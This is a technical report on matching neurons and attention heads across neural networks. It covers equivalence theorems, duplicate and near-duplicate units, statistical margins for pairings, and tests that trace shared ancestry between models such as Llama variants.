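In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved that for one type of network, the function does determine the weights as long as no neuron is redundant. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the theorem and examines the networks it leaves out. These networks have one hidden layer and use the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A network is reducible if at least one of the following holds:

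1. A neuron has an outgoing weight of zero.
2. A neuron has an incoming weight of zero, so its activation is constant.
3. Two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias.
4. Two neurons have opposite incoming weights and biases, so one is the mirror image of the other.

Sussmann showed that a network is reducible exactly when a network with fewer hidden neurons could compute the same function. If two irreducible networks compute the same function, you can turn one into the other by reordering its neurons and reversing the signs of all the weights of some of them, so there is only one way to pair their neurons. Fefferman and Markel's theorem extends this kind of result to tanh networks with many layers, under conditions that exclude repeated units.

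An irreducible network with h hidden neurons has 2ʰ·h! equivalent weight settings, all isolated points. Farrugia-Roberts proves that the equivalent settings of a reducible network are instead all connected, so its weights can move continuously from any of them to any other without changing the function. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 do different jobs and neuron 3 is a twin of neuron 2. Moving all of neuron 3's outgoing weight to neuron 2 leaves neuron 3 with no effect. Neuron 3 can then take on neuron 1's incoming weight and bias, then its outgoing weight, which leaves neuron 1 with no effect. Two more moves of the same kind put neuron 2's job in position 1 and neuron 1's old job in position 2. Two neurons that were never alike have then exchanged places without changing the network's output at any point, so their positions no longer identify them, though their activations still would.

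Farrugia-Roberts also gives an algorithm that reduces any two equivalent networks of this type to the same standard form. It merges twins by adding their outgoing weights, removes other redundant neurons, and standardizes the signs and the order. This suggests merging exact copies before pairing neurons across networks. In the four networks above, every merged neuron has an outgoing weight of 4, so the match is perfect.

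Training can produce exact duplicates, even though weight settings that contain them make up a negligible fraction of all possible settings. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained many networks with up to five hidden neurons, a single output and no biases. Depending on network size, 10 to 30% of runs ended with at least two neurons with identical incoming weights. Adding biases removed almost all of these cases. Since most practical networks have biases or many outputs, exact duplicates are probably rare in them. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that very few of the apparent duplicates in GPT-2 were exact copies.

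Having no copies doesn't always make the pairing unique. Vlačić and Bölcskei give an example with the clipped ReLU function ρ, which equals its input between 0 and 1 and stays at 0 below and 1 above:

$$\rho(x)=\tfrac12\,\rho(2x)+\tfrac12\,\rho(2x-1)$$

One network might use the single neuron on the left, and another might use the two on the right. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the single neuron has a correlation of 0.89 with each of the other two. The scores are tied even though no neuron is a copy of another. The true counterpart of the single neuron is the other two together.

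For some activation functions, this cannot happen. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026) proves that in networks without biases, nearly every polynomial activation function of high enough degree makes the weights unique, up to reordering, unless some neuron is inactive or duplicates another. For ReLU networks, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) show in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that if a design has at least two inputs and at least two neurons in every hidden layer, the function determines the weights, up to reordering and rescaling, throughout some region of weight-space. But they also construct a region where the weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though no narrower network of the same design could compute it. Removing every redundant neuron therefore does not guarantee a unique match in a deep ReLU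 network.

### Two heads with the same QK matrix

Attention heads have a version of the same problem. Two heads with the same QK matrix have the same attention pattern. If N₁ and N₂ are their OV matrices, they jointly add to token m

$$\sum_n a_{mn}x_nN_1+\sum_n a_{mn}x_nN_2=\sum_n a_{mn}x_n\,(N_1+N_2)$$

so the output depends only on the sum S = N₁ + N₂. Unlike two neurons, the heads can't split this sum in just any way, because a head of size d has an OV matrix of rank at most d.

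The possible splits still form a continuum, and it is possible to count its dimensions. Suppose S has rank 2d, the highest that two heads can produce. Then S = PQᵀ, where P and Q each have 2d independent columns, and every split has the form

$$N_1=P\,E\,Q^{\top},\qquad N_2=P\,(I-E)\,Q^{\top}$$

Here E is a 2d × 2d matrix. Both E and I − E must have rank d, so E must be a projection, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. A projection of rank d is determined by the d-dimensional space it projects onto and the d-dimensional space it sends to zero. Each space has d² free parameters, so E has 2d², or 8,192 for two heads of size 64.

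The smallest case has d = 1 and a residual stream with two coordinates. Let S be the identity matrix, and let networks A and B split it as follows:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{A}}\;=\;\underbrace{\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{B}}$$

In A, each head copies one coordinate. In B, one head writes the average of the two coordinates to both, and the other writes half their difference (first minus second) to the first and the negative of that to the second. The two attention layers compute the same function, but each OV matrix in A has a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5 with each OV matrix in B, so no reordering of B's heads turns them into A's.

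The equivalence theorem for attention layers excludes this case by requiring every head in a layer to have a different QK matrix. With rotary position encoding, the matrix that determines a head's attention scores depends on the distance between tokens, and Tran and colleagues need only assume that any two heads' matrices differ at some distance. Two heads whose matrices match at distance zero can therefore still be distinguished at other distances.

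Trained heads rarely have exactly equal QK matrices, but a similar argument applies when their attention patterns are close. Moving a part T of the OV matrix from one head to another changes the output only by the difference between their patterns, multiplied by xT. If the patterns nearly agree on ordinary text, training does little to favor one division of the OV weights between the heads over another, and independent runs may well end up with different ones.

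The evidence on how much heads repeat each other is rather scattered. *Optimizing Knowledge Distillation in Transformers* (2025) shows three randomly chosen heads from one layer of GPT2-XL with very similar attention patterns, but only on a single text sample. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) covers 50 linguistic phenomena in four translation models and concludes that training seems to produce redundancy in what heads do. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) measures redundancy by the distance between heads' attention patterns and by the similarity of the features they carry over.

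### Near duplicates and the size of the margin

Ties among real units are usually approximate. Suppose neurons A1 and A2 are near duplicates in one network, and B1 and B2 are near duplicates in another:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| A2 | 0.980 | 0.981 |

Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 1.962, while the crossed pairing gives 1.960. The margin is 0.002. Whether this is enough depends on how the twins differ. Let z be a neuron's activations after rescaling to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A correlation is the average product of two such records, so the margin is

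$$\overline{(z_{A1}-z_{A2})(z_{B1}-z_{B2})}=2c\,\sqrt{(1-\rho_A)(1-\rho_B)}$$

where ρ_A is the correlation between A1 and A2, ρ_B is the correlation between B1 and B2, and c is the correlation between the two differences. What the twins have in common drops out. The formula also sets a limit on the margin before anyone compares the networks, because c cannot exceed 1. If either pair consists of exact copies, the margin must be zero.

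A margin of 0.002 can be weak or strong evidence for the pairing, depending on ρ_A and ρ_B. If both are 0.98, the largest possible margin is 0.04, so c is only 0.05, and almost nothing that distinguishes A1 from A2 recurs in B. If both are 0.999, the largest possible margin is 0.002, so c is 1. The twins then differ very little, but they differ in exactly the same way in both networks, which is excellent evidence for the pairing.

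Sampling error follows the same pattern. With twins that correlate at 0.98 and roughly bell-shaped activations, the standard error of the margin is about 0.04/√n for n independent inputs. With 1,000 inputs it is 0.0013, which gives a 95% interval of about −0.0005 to 0.0045, so the crossed pairing remains possible. With a million inputs the standard error is 0.00004, and the margin is clearly above zero. For twins that correlate at 0.999 with c = 1, a thousand inputs are enough. These figures are optimistic in practice because tokens from the same document are not independent and neurons that rarely fire produce much noisier scores.

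Even a margin clearly above zero holds only for the kind of data that produced it. If the margin is 0.002 on prose and −0.003 on computer code, and the neurons' averages and variances are the same on both, the straight pairing wins on mixtures with less than 40% code and the crossed pairing wins on mixtures with more. More tokens from the same mixture would make the result more certain for that mixture, but would not show that the same pairing wins in general.

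More data resolves a tie only if the units differ on that kind of data and the sample was too small to show it. Exact copies stay tied on every input. If different kinds of text favour different pairings, the researcher can say which pairing fits which kind, but has no basis for calling any one pairing correct in general.

Kutomanov's method handles exact ties by finding neurons that are on and off at the same sample points and applying the Hungarian algorithm only to the distinct ones. This is a useful precaution, but some of these duplicates may result from a sparse sample. Two ReLU neurons can switch on at slightly different boundaries with no sample point between them, and a denser sample would separate them.

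### Unequal counts

Two networks may also have different numbers of the same kind of unit. *Convergent Learning* gives a hypothetical example in which one network has six filters for human faces and another covers the same range of faces with five. One-to-one matching then pairs five of the six with face filters and the sixth with an almost unrelated filter.

Suppose the first network has six face filters and the second has five. If the face filters are all equally similar across the networks, the choice of which one to leave unmatched is arbitrary. There are 720 ways to match the five filters with five of the six, and each of the six is left over in 120 of them. A researcher who looked only at the result might conclude that one face filter is unique to the first network. If the layers have equal width, the second network must also have a surplus of some other kind, such as an extra edge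 detector, and the matching may pair the extra face filter with it. Requiring a minimum score removes that pair but doesn't show which face filter should have been left over.

How units share a job can also depend on how many there are. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes small attention models trained to solve two regression tasks from examples in the input. In the four-head model, each task had its own pair of heads, while in the three-head model, every head contributed to both tasks. A head from the three-head model therefore has no single counterpart in the four-head model, even though both models solve the same tasks.

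Biologists face similar problems when they compare serially homologous parts, such as vertebrae, between species. Nearly all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, so biologists can reasonably match a giraffe's third with a mouse's third. But a swan has more than twenty, so counting from the skull would match its tenth with a vertebra in the mouse's chest. Matching by region avoids this. Evidence from the Hox genes, which help lay out the body from head to tail, supports this method, because their activity changes at the border between neck and chest in both birds and mammals. However, matching by region does not determine which of the swan's neck vertebrae corresponds to the mouse's third.

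Some members of a series can still be matched individually across species. The first two neck vertebrae, which carry and turn the head, have distinctive shapes in both swans and mice. But centipedes have anywhere from 15 to more than 190 pairs of legs, depending on the species, so it makes little sense to ask for the exact counterpart of the fortieth pair. Some biologists therefore allow homology to be partial and specify which aspects of two parts are the same. Neural networks offer even less evidence for a match than skeletons do, because the units in a layer, unlike vertebrae, have no fixed order.

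### Heads that share a job or stand in for each other

The best-studied group of heads with a shared job is in GPT-2 Small. These heads perform indirect object identification, the earlier example of finishing a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. Three heads, called name movers, write the correct name to the output, and earlier work identified eight backup heads that can do so when the name movers are missing. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing the three name movers changes the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group alone.

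This makes it hard to match heads by their effects. Suppose a name mover always writes 1, a backup writes 1 minus the name mover's output, and a third head always writes 0. In the intact model, both the backup and the third head write 0, and removing either has no effect. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, the same influence on the output and the same knock-out effect. In such cases, no score based on those measurements can tell them apart, however much data there is.

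A different experiment can break this tie. Gong and colleagues measure how much a head's knock-out effect grows after the removal of a given set of heads R:

$$\text{growth}(u)=\mathcal{E}(u\text{ removed, given that }R\text{ is missing})-\mathcal{E}(u\text{ removed from the intact model})$$

where 𝓔 is the size of the change in the model's output. In the example, the growth is positive for the backup and zero for the third head. In GPT-2 Small, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time by this score, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the score depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much harm their removal does.

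The 94.1% overstates the quality of the ranking. Only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups, and the average precision, which depends more on the top of the list, was 0.557. The score also doesn't distinguish one backup from another, only backups from other heads. If two runs each have eight backups with the same growth, there are 8! = 40,320 ways to pair them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups are dormant. Instead of deleting the signal from an important unit, they vary it gradually, with λ = 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite case. By their rule, a downstream unit's contribution follows a straight line, own + γλ. If γ is negative, the unit already opposes the signal in the intact model, and deleting the signal removes the opposing term γλ, leaving only the unit's own contribution. Of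 the ten heads in GPT-2 Small's name circuit that the intervention could reach, seven followed this rule, all with a negative γ.

If this account is right, perfect ties between backups and irrelevant heads may be rare, since a unit with a negative γ has an effect all along. Own and γ could also serve as two more scores for comparing heads between runs, though Ahmad and colleagues did not use them this way. Most of their evidence comes from neurons and other single directions in four larger models, where 68 of 81 had a γ reliably different from zero. Their evidence for heads is much weaker, since it comes from only ten heads in one circuit. Gong and colleagues' proof holds either way, because it shows only that perfectly dormant backups are possible.

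The number of backup heads may also differ between closely related models. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on the name task and found that the model became better at compensating for the loss of head 9.9. The paper suggests that fine-tuning adds backup heads but did not test this.

### Near-twins that compute something together

Merging similar neurons is safe only if they really are redundant. Martinelli and colleagues describe pairs of neurons whose incoming weights become more and more alike during training while their outgoing weights grow in opposite directions. Let the incoming weights be w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1 and ε is small, and let the outgoing weights be c/2 + a/(2ε) and c/2 − a/(2ε). As ε shrinks, the sum of the two neurons' contributions approaches

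$$c\,\sigma(w^{\top}x)+a\,(\Delta^{\top}x)\,\sigma'(w^{\top}x)$$

The second term, which neither neuron could compute alone, multiplies a linear function of the input by the slope of the activation function. This is a gated linear unit, in which the slope controls how much of the linear function gets through.

For example, suppose two neurons receive the same input x and use the smooth activation function softplus, log(1 + eᶻ). Their incoming weights are 1.01 and 0.99, and their outgoing weights are 50 and −50. At x = 2 they contribute about 107.2 and −105.5, which sum to 1.76, the same value the formula gives. Merging the neurons as if they were exact copies would give an outgoing weight of 50 − 50 = 0 and delete this contribution. If a second network had the same pair in the opposite order, averaging the networks without swapping the neurons would also set both outgoing weights to zero.

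The neurons' activations are almost identical, so correlation separates the possible matches by only a tiny margin, but the outgoing weights distinguish the neurons. In both networks, the neuron with the larger incoming weight has the positive outgoing weight. If the neurons were exact copies, the network's function would not determine how their outgoing weights differ.

Martinelli and colleagues found such pairs after training from ordinary random starts on all their regression datasets, more often when the target function was rough. In networks with three hidden layers, the pairs appeared in every layer. Some groups had more than two neurons. These networks were small, and nobody has yet measured how common the pairs are in large language models. A researcher who finds near-twins can check whether they are such a pair by looking for large outgoing weights of opposite sign.

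### Detecting an undetermined pairing

The check can begin inside each network, before any matching. *Convergent Learning* also computed the correlations between units in the same layer of one network. Computing any other matching score between those units likewise reveals the groups of repeated units. For correlation, the formula above gives the largest margin that two twins could have.

Each matched pair should have its own margin, which is the amount the best total falls when that pair is forbidden and the assignment problem is solved again. In the three-neuron table used earlier to compare the pairing rules, the best total was 2.35. Forbidding A1–B2 lowers it to 1.90, so that pair has a margin of 0.45. Forbidding A3–B3 lowers it to 1.50, for a margin of 0.85. The Hungarian algorithm can repair a pairing in about n² steps after a pair is forbidden, so computing the margins for a whole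 layer takes about as long as the matching itself.

Resampling shows whether the margins are larger than the sampling error. Several hundred times, the researcher draws a new set of documents from the original sample, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the scores and the matching. The researcher draws whole documents because tokens within a document are related. If A1 matches B1 in 60% of the samples and B2 in the other 40%, the individual pairing is undetermined. But if A1 and A2 always match B1 and B2, in either order, there is good evidence that the two groups correspond.

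Exact copies can pass this test merely because of how the program breaks ties. When two pairings have the same total, it normally picks the same one every time, so an arbitrary pair may appear in 100% of the samples. Shuffling the units before each run prevents this. Resampling from one mixture of inputs also cannot show whether another mixture would favour a different pair, so the matching is worth repeating separately on prose, code and other kinds of input.

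If a tie remains, a second score may break it. This could be the similarity of OV matrices after aligning the residual streams for heads with similar attention patterns, the effect on the output vocabulary for neurons with similar activations, or the growth in knock-out effect for possible backups. The second score must measure something that the function or the experiment fixes. Neither fixes how outgoing weight is divided between exact copies, so a score based on that division cannot break the tie. Almost any score will differ slightly between two twins, so the researcher should also require a clear margin on the second score, and should choose that score before seeing which match it supports.

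## What shared ancestry can settle

Similarity scores compare units as they are after training, so they can't distinguish units that ended up alike. Shared ancestry can match such units by their origin. If one network is a fine-tuned copy of another, neuron 500 in the copy started out as neuron 500 in the original, however many near-duplicates it has.

### Why fine-tuning leaves units in place

Fine-tuning starts from a complete copy of the weights and changes them in small steps, none of which reorders the units. Two neurons could swap places only if each one's weights gradually changed into the other's, and training normally does nothing to cause this.

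A neuron can also remain recognizable after its weights change a lot. In the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Meta's family of open language models, each neuron has 4,096 inputs and each layer has 11,008 neurons. If fine-tuning adds a random change one-tenth as long as a neuron's original incoming weight vector, the new and old weights still have a cosine similarity of about 0.995. If the change is as long as the original vector, the similarity is about 0.71. Among 11,008 randomly oriented neurons, the closest match to the original would have a similarity of only about 0.06.

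How much the weights change depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, left 70 to 95% of weights unchanged in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025), while supervised fine-tuning on example answers left only 5 to 15% unchanged. But small changes to nearly every weight don't move any unit to a different position. Very long fine-tuning is riskier. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found moderate changes after two passes over a set of mathematics examples and extremely large ones after 32.

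The index also carries over between siblings, networks fine-tuned separately from the same base. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) trained a model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and identified neurons that control its behavior. Intervening on the same neurons still steered the model with a second adapter trained from another seed. This case is easy because LoRA leaves the base weights frozen.

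### Why independent runs share no order

For independent runs, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, prove that the index carries no information at all. They treat training as a function A that turns starting weights θ⁰ into finished weights. A includes the data, their order and every other choice, so two runs can use the same data and still count as independent if their starting weights do. The proof needs two assumptions about the first network:

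1. Reordering the units of a layer doesn't change how likely a set of starting weights is.
2. Reordering the units before training gives the same result as reordering them afterwards, so π(A(θ⁰)) = A(π(θ⁰)) for every reordering π.

Standard random initialization satisfies the first assumption, as explained at the start of this report. Common training rules, such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam, satisfy the second because they treat all units alike. A rule with a different learning rate for each unit index would violate it. The argument has four steps.

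1. Let θ₁ be the first finished network, and reorder its units by π. By assumption 2, the result is exactly what training would have produced from the reordered start.
2. By assumption 1, the reordered start was as likely as the original one. So π(θ₁) has the same probability distribution as θ₁.
3. The second network, θ₂, is independent of θ₁. The pair (π(θ₁), θ₂) therefore has the same distribution as the pair (θ₁, θ₂).
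4. Match the units by any procedure that ignores their numbers. Reordering the first network reorders the matching in the same way, so by step 3 the reordered matching is as likely as the original. This holds for every π, so all h! matchings of h units are equally likely.

In a layer of three neurons, each of the six matchings has probability 1/6, so neuron 2 in one network is equally likely to match neuron 1, 2 or 3 in the other. The two networks may still contain very similar neurons, because the theorem only concerns their numbering.

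The proof allows the second network to be produced in any way, as long as it is independent of the first. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, violates assumption 2 once its random choices are fixed, because those choices refer to units by index. Zhu and colleagues cover this case with a version of the theorem that requires only that reordering the units leave the probabilities of the results unchanged. If a layer has repeated units, step 4 also requires the program to break ties at random.

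### A test for common descent

The theorem leads to a statistical test. The first step is to match the units of a layer one to one with the Hungarian algorithm or a relative, scoring pairs by the cosine similarity of their incoming weights or activations. The next is to compute the Spearman rank correlation between this matching and the identity, which pairs every unit with its own index. If unit i matches unit m(i), the correlation is

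$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}\big(m(i)-i\big)^2}{h(h^2-1)},\qquad t=r\sqrt{\frac{h-2}{1-r^2}}$$

The value t converts r into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if all matchings are equally likely. If there are five units and only the first two are swapped, the squared differences add up to 2 and r is 0.9.

In a layer of 11,008 neurons, even a weak correlation between matched indices is statistically significant. If r is 0.05, then t = 0.05·√(11,006/0.9975) ≈ 5.25, and the p-value is below one in ten million. The correlation would be roughly 0.05 if 550 neurons matched their own index and the rest matched at random. The test can therefore establish that two networks share ancestry even when about 95% of the matched pairs are wrong. Once shared ancestry is established, a neuron's index is better evidence of its counterpart than the matching is, provided nobody has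 reordered the units.

Zhu and colleagues combined the p-values from all 32 layers of neurons, which are independent of each other when the networks are. They applied the test to 21 models with the Llama-7B design, which form 210 pairs, 69 with shared ancestry and 141 without. It detected all 69. Four of the comparisons with Llama 2-7B show the pattern:

| Model | Shares ancestry | p-value from weights | p-value from activations | Difference in outputs (log scale) |
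|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (first version) | No | 0.60 | 0.25 | −11.10 |
| Amber | No | 0.36 | 0.88 | −10.69 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.87 |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.62 |

Comparing outputs would have been misleading, because Code Llama's outputs differ more from its ancestor's than the outputs of two unrelated models differ from each other. The test also detected that Llemma, a mathematics model, descends from Llama 2, even after 750 billion tokens of further training.

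As a control, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same dataset, with different starting weights and data orders, and compared them after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The p-values from weights and activations ranged from 0.12 to 0.82, which gave no evidence that training on the same data leads matching units to have the same numbers in both models.

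### When someone has shuffled the units

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by reordering the units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues built a variant that doesn't depend on their order. Each neuron in a Llama model has two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up. It applies the activation function to the gate signal and multiplies the result by the up signal. Any reordering of the neurons that preserves the model's output must move both sets of weights together. The variant matches the two models' neurons once by their gate signals and once by their up signals, then computes the rank correlation between the two matchings.

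Suppose a copy has three neurons in the order 3, 1, 2. Both matchings recover that order, so their correlation with each other is 1, although each has a correlation of −0.5 with the identity permutation. The variant gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all 69 related pairs. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when pairs are unrelated.

The theorem doesn't guarantee this even spread. If two independent runs develop the same neuron, its gate and up signals may both lead to the same counterpart, and the matchings will agree without shared ancestry. One of the paper's experiments suggests this can happen. The researchers replaced a layer of neurons in Vicuna with a randomly initialized one and trained it to imitate the old layer's outputs. They did this for each of the 32 layers, and every value stayed below 10⁻²⁶. The new neurons inherited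 no weights from the old ones, so a low value for a layer doesn't prove that its neurons descend from their matches. The researchers present the result as robustness against a determined adversary, which is reasonable for tracing whole models.

In the OLMo control, the variant's values fell from 0.81 to 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 as training went on. They would fall like this if the two runs were slowly converging, but four values are too few to establish a trend, and the even spread over 141 unrelated pairs counts against it.

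Another approach avoids matching neurons. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply a layer's outgoing weight matrix by its incoming one. The product is a sum over neurons, so their order doesn't affect it. They then subtract a component that unrelated networks also share and compare what remains to get a score. On two sets of small networks, this score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from independent networks and from distilled ones, which are trained from fresh weights to imitate another network. The score shows whether two networks are related, but not which neurons correspond.

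### Tracing a pruned model

A block can keep a detectable match to its ancestor even when its number changes. Meta reported that it had made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B from 32 blocks to 28 and from 14,336 neurons per block to 8,192. (A block is one layer of attention heads followed by one layer of neurons.) Zhu and colleagues ran the shuffle-proof variant on all 896 pairs of blocks and accepted values below 0.0001 as matches. Every block of the smaller model matched exactly one block of the larger, in the same order. Blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no match, so pruning evidently removed them. Pairing blocks by number would therefore go wrong from block 11 onwards. For example, block 28 of the smaller model descends from block 32 of the larger.

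In the first block, the matched neurons came from all over the original 14,336, not just the first 8,192. The matching gives a candidate parent for each surviving neuron, but nobody outside Meta can check the individual pairs without its record of the pruning.

The method was less complete for Llama 3.2-1B, tracing 13 of 16 blocks. Blocks 6 to 11 matched blocks 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21 of the larger model, and the last two matched blocks 31 and 32. Continuing the spacing would make blocks 24, 27 and 30 the parents of the three untraced blocks. This is a sensible guess, but the test did not detect those matches.

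Such reconstruction matters because many models have no recorded parentage. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that this is true of over 60% of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Zhu and colleagues' test can't distinguish a parent and child from two siblings, but *Witness Overlap* (2026) does so by adding a third model from the same family. Separate fine-tuning runs tend to move the weights in different directions, so the paths from a parent to two of its children have little in common. The paths from one child to the parent and to the other child overlap more, because both begin by undoing the first child's training. Whether two models are parent and child or siblings usually matters little for matching units, since siblings inherit their numbering from the same parent.

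### Units copied on purpose

Developers sometimes create repeated units deliberately. *Net2Net* (2015) introduced a way to widen a trained network without changing its function. It keeps the n existing neurons and fills each new position with a copy of a randomly chosen one. A function g records the parent g(j) of every neuron j. As *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) sets out, the copies keep the parent's incoming weights and share its outgoing weight equally:

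$$w'_j=w_{g(j)},\qquad a'_j=\frac{a_{g(j)}}{c_j}$$

where c_j is the number of neurons that now have the same parent as j. In the two-neuron network from the start of this report, neuron 1 had an outgoing weight of 3. Copying it to a new position 3 gives neurons 1 and 3 outgoing weights of 1.5 each. For the input (2, 1), the output is 1.5·3 − 2·2 + 1.5·3 = 5, as before.

The record g shows which neuron each copy came from, but not which copy is the counterpart of the parent. Neuron 1 kept its number and neuron 3 is new, but this is only a difference in numbering, because swapping them gives exactly the same network. Further training doesn't help if it treats units alike. By assumption 2 above, a swap that leaves the starting weights unchanged also leaves the finished weights unchanged, so exact copies stay identical.

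To prevent this, developers usually add a little noise. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) adds it to the new neurons or some of the duplicated weights when widening language models. If only the new copy receives noise, the old copy will start out more similar to the parent neuron. Both copies are still equally descended from the parent, since both got their weights from it.

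Suppose two developers separately widen the same network by copying neuron 1 once. Shared ancestry establishes that neuron 1 and its copy in one network correspond as a group to the pair in the other, but it doesn't determine which neuron matches which. If the networks instead branched off after the neuron was copied and noise was added, the two neurons already differed in their shared ancestor, so they can be matched one to one by index.

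Mixture-of-experts models can involve copying on a much larger scale. They replace a layer of neurons with several parallel layers, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *Sparse Upcycling* (2022), every expert starts as a copy of the same layer from an ordinary ("dense") model. The experts all produce the same output at first, so the router's initial choices don't affect the result, as *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) points out. They diverge during training as the router sends them different tokens. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that Qwen2 and MiniCPM used this method, and that Mixtral reportedly did too.

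If a dense layer with 1,000 neurons is upcycled into eight experts, neuron 5 of the dense layer has eight descendants among the new layer's 8,000 neurons, one at position 5 in each expert. For two models upcycled separately from the same dense model, ancestry narrows the candidates for a neuron's match from 8,000 to eight. If the models' routers are initialized randomly and independently, and training treats the experts alike, the experts' numbers give no information about which experts match, by the same argument as for neurons. That leaves 8! = 40,320 ways to pair the experts. Each of these determines the pairing of all 8,000 neurons, because the neurons keep their order within each expert.

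Other recipes change the number of candidates, so matching requires knowing which one the developers used. An example in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) cuts the dense layer in half and makes two copies of each half, giving four experts. Each original neuron then has two descendants instead of four. *Marco-MoE* (2026) also slices the dense layer into smaller experts, but re-initializes some of their weights to make them differ. A neuron whose weights were all re-initialized has no ancestor in the dense model, whatever its index.

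### Runs that share only their early training

Some networks share their starting weights and part of their training, then train separately. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers for k steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different data orders and random image alterations. They then checked for a barrier, a rise in classification error along the straight line between the two copies' weights. They counted the copies as connected if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

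| Network | Training images | Shared training needed for connection |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

For every network except LeNet, the error between copies that separated at the very start rose to the level of random guessing. When the researchers gave late-separating copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks a full-length training run, they found practically the same barriers, so having less time to drift apart does not explain the result. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 and also found that a fairly short shared period was enough.

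A low barrier means that averaging units with the same index works, so for a layer as a whole, their roles are compatible from that point on. A high barrier could mean that the units swapped positions, or that they kept their positions but developed different functions.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tried to separate these possibilities. They trained two identical copies of ResNet-20 with the same data order, but slightly changed the weights of one. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. Re-matching the units with Ainsworth and colleagues' weight matching did not lower the barriers, so they conclude that the copies had learned different functions, not just reordered the same units. They acknowledge that a better matching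 method might find a reordering that lowers the barriers.

Weight matching found no better order than the original for the units in fine-tuned vision transformers and BERT language models. This is consistent with fine-tuning keeping units in place, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because weight matching starts from the original order and can stop there even when a better match exists.

Unit identity therefore seems to settle early in these image classifiers, though a barrier is a property of whole networks and can't show when any single unit settled. More shared training doesn't always lower barriers. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two language tasks, copies that started from the most heavily pre-trained checkpoint had the largest barriers.

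### The same unit with a different job

A head's function can change even within a single training run, where its ancestry is certain. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tested every head for induction at successive checkpoints of three language models with about a billion total or active parameters. Of the heads in either the first or the final set of induction heads, only about a third were in both. In OLMo 1B this was because more heads began doing induction, but in Pythia 1B and OLMoE some of the early heads also stopped. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that many function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, began as induction heads and gradually lost that behavior. No head changed in the other direction.

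For each of three tasks, *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) selected 200 neurons in a base model and 200 in its instruction-tuned version. Only 8 to 29% of the selected neurons had the same layer and index in both models. The paper concludes that fine-tuning largely replaces the individual neurons, but a neuron that drops from 190th to 210th in the ranking counts as replaced even if it has hardly changed. The overlap is also far above chance. Two random sets of 200 from the 131,072 neurons in Llama 3.2-1B would share 0.3 neurons on average, while the selected sets shared 17 to 39.

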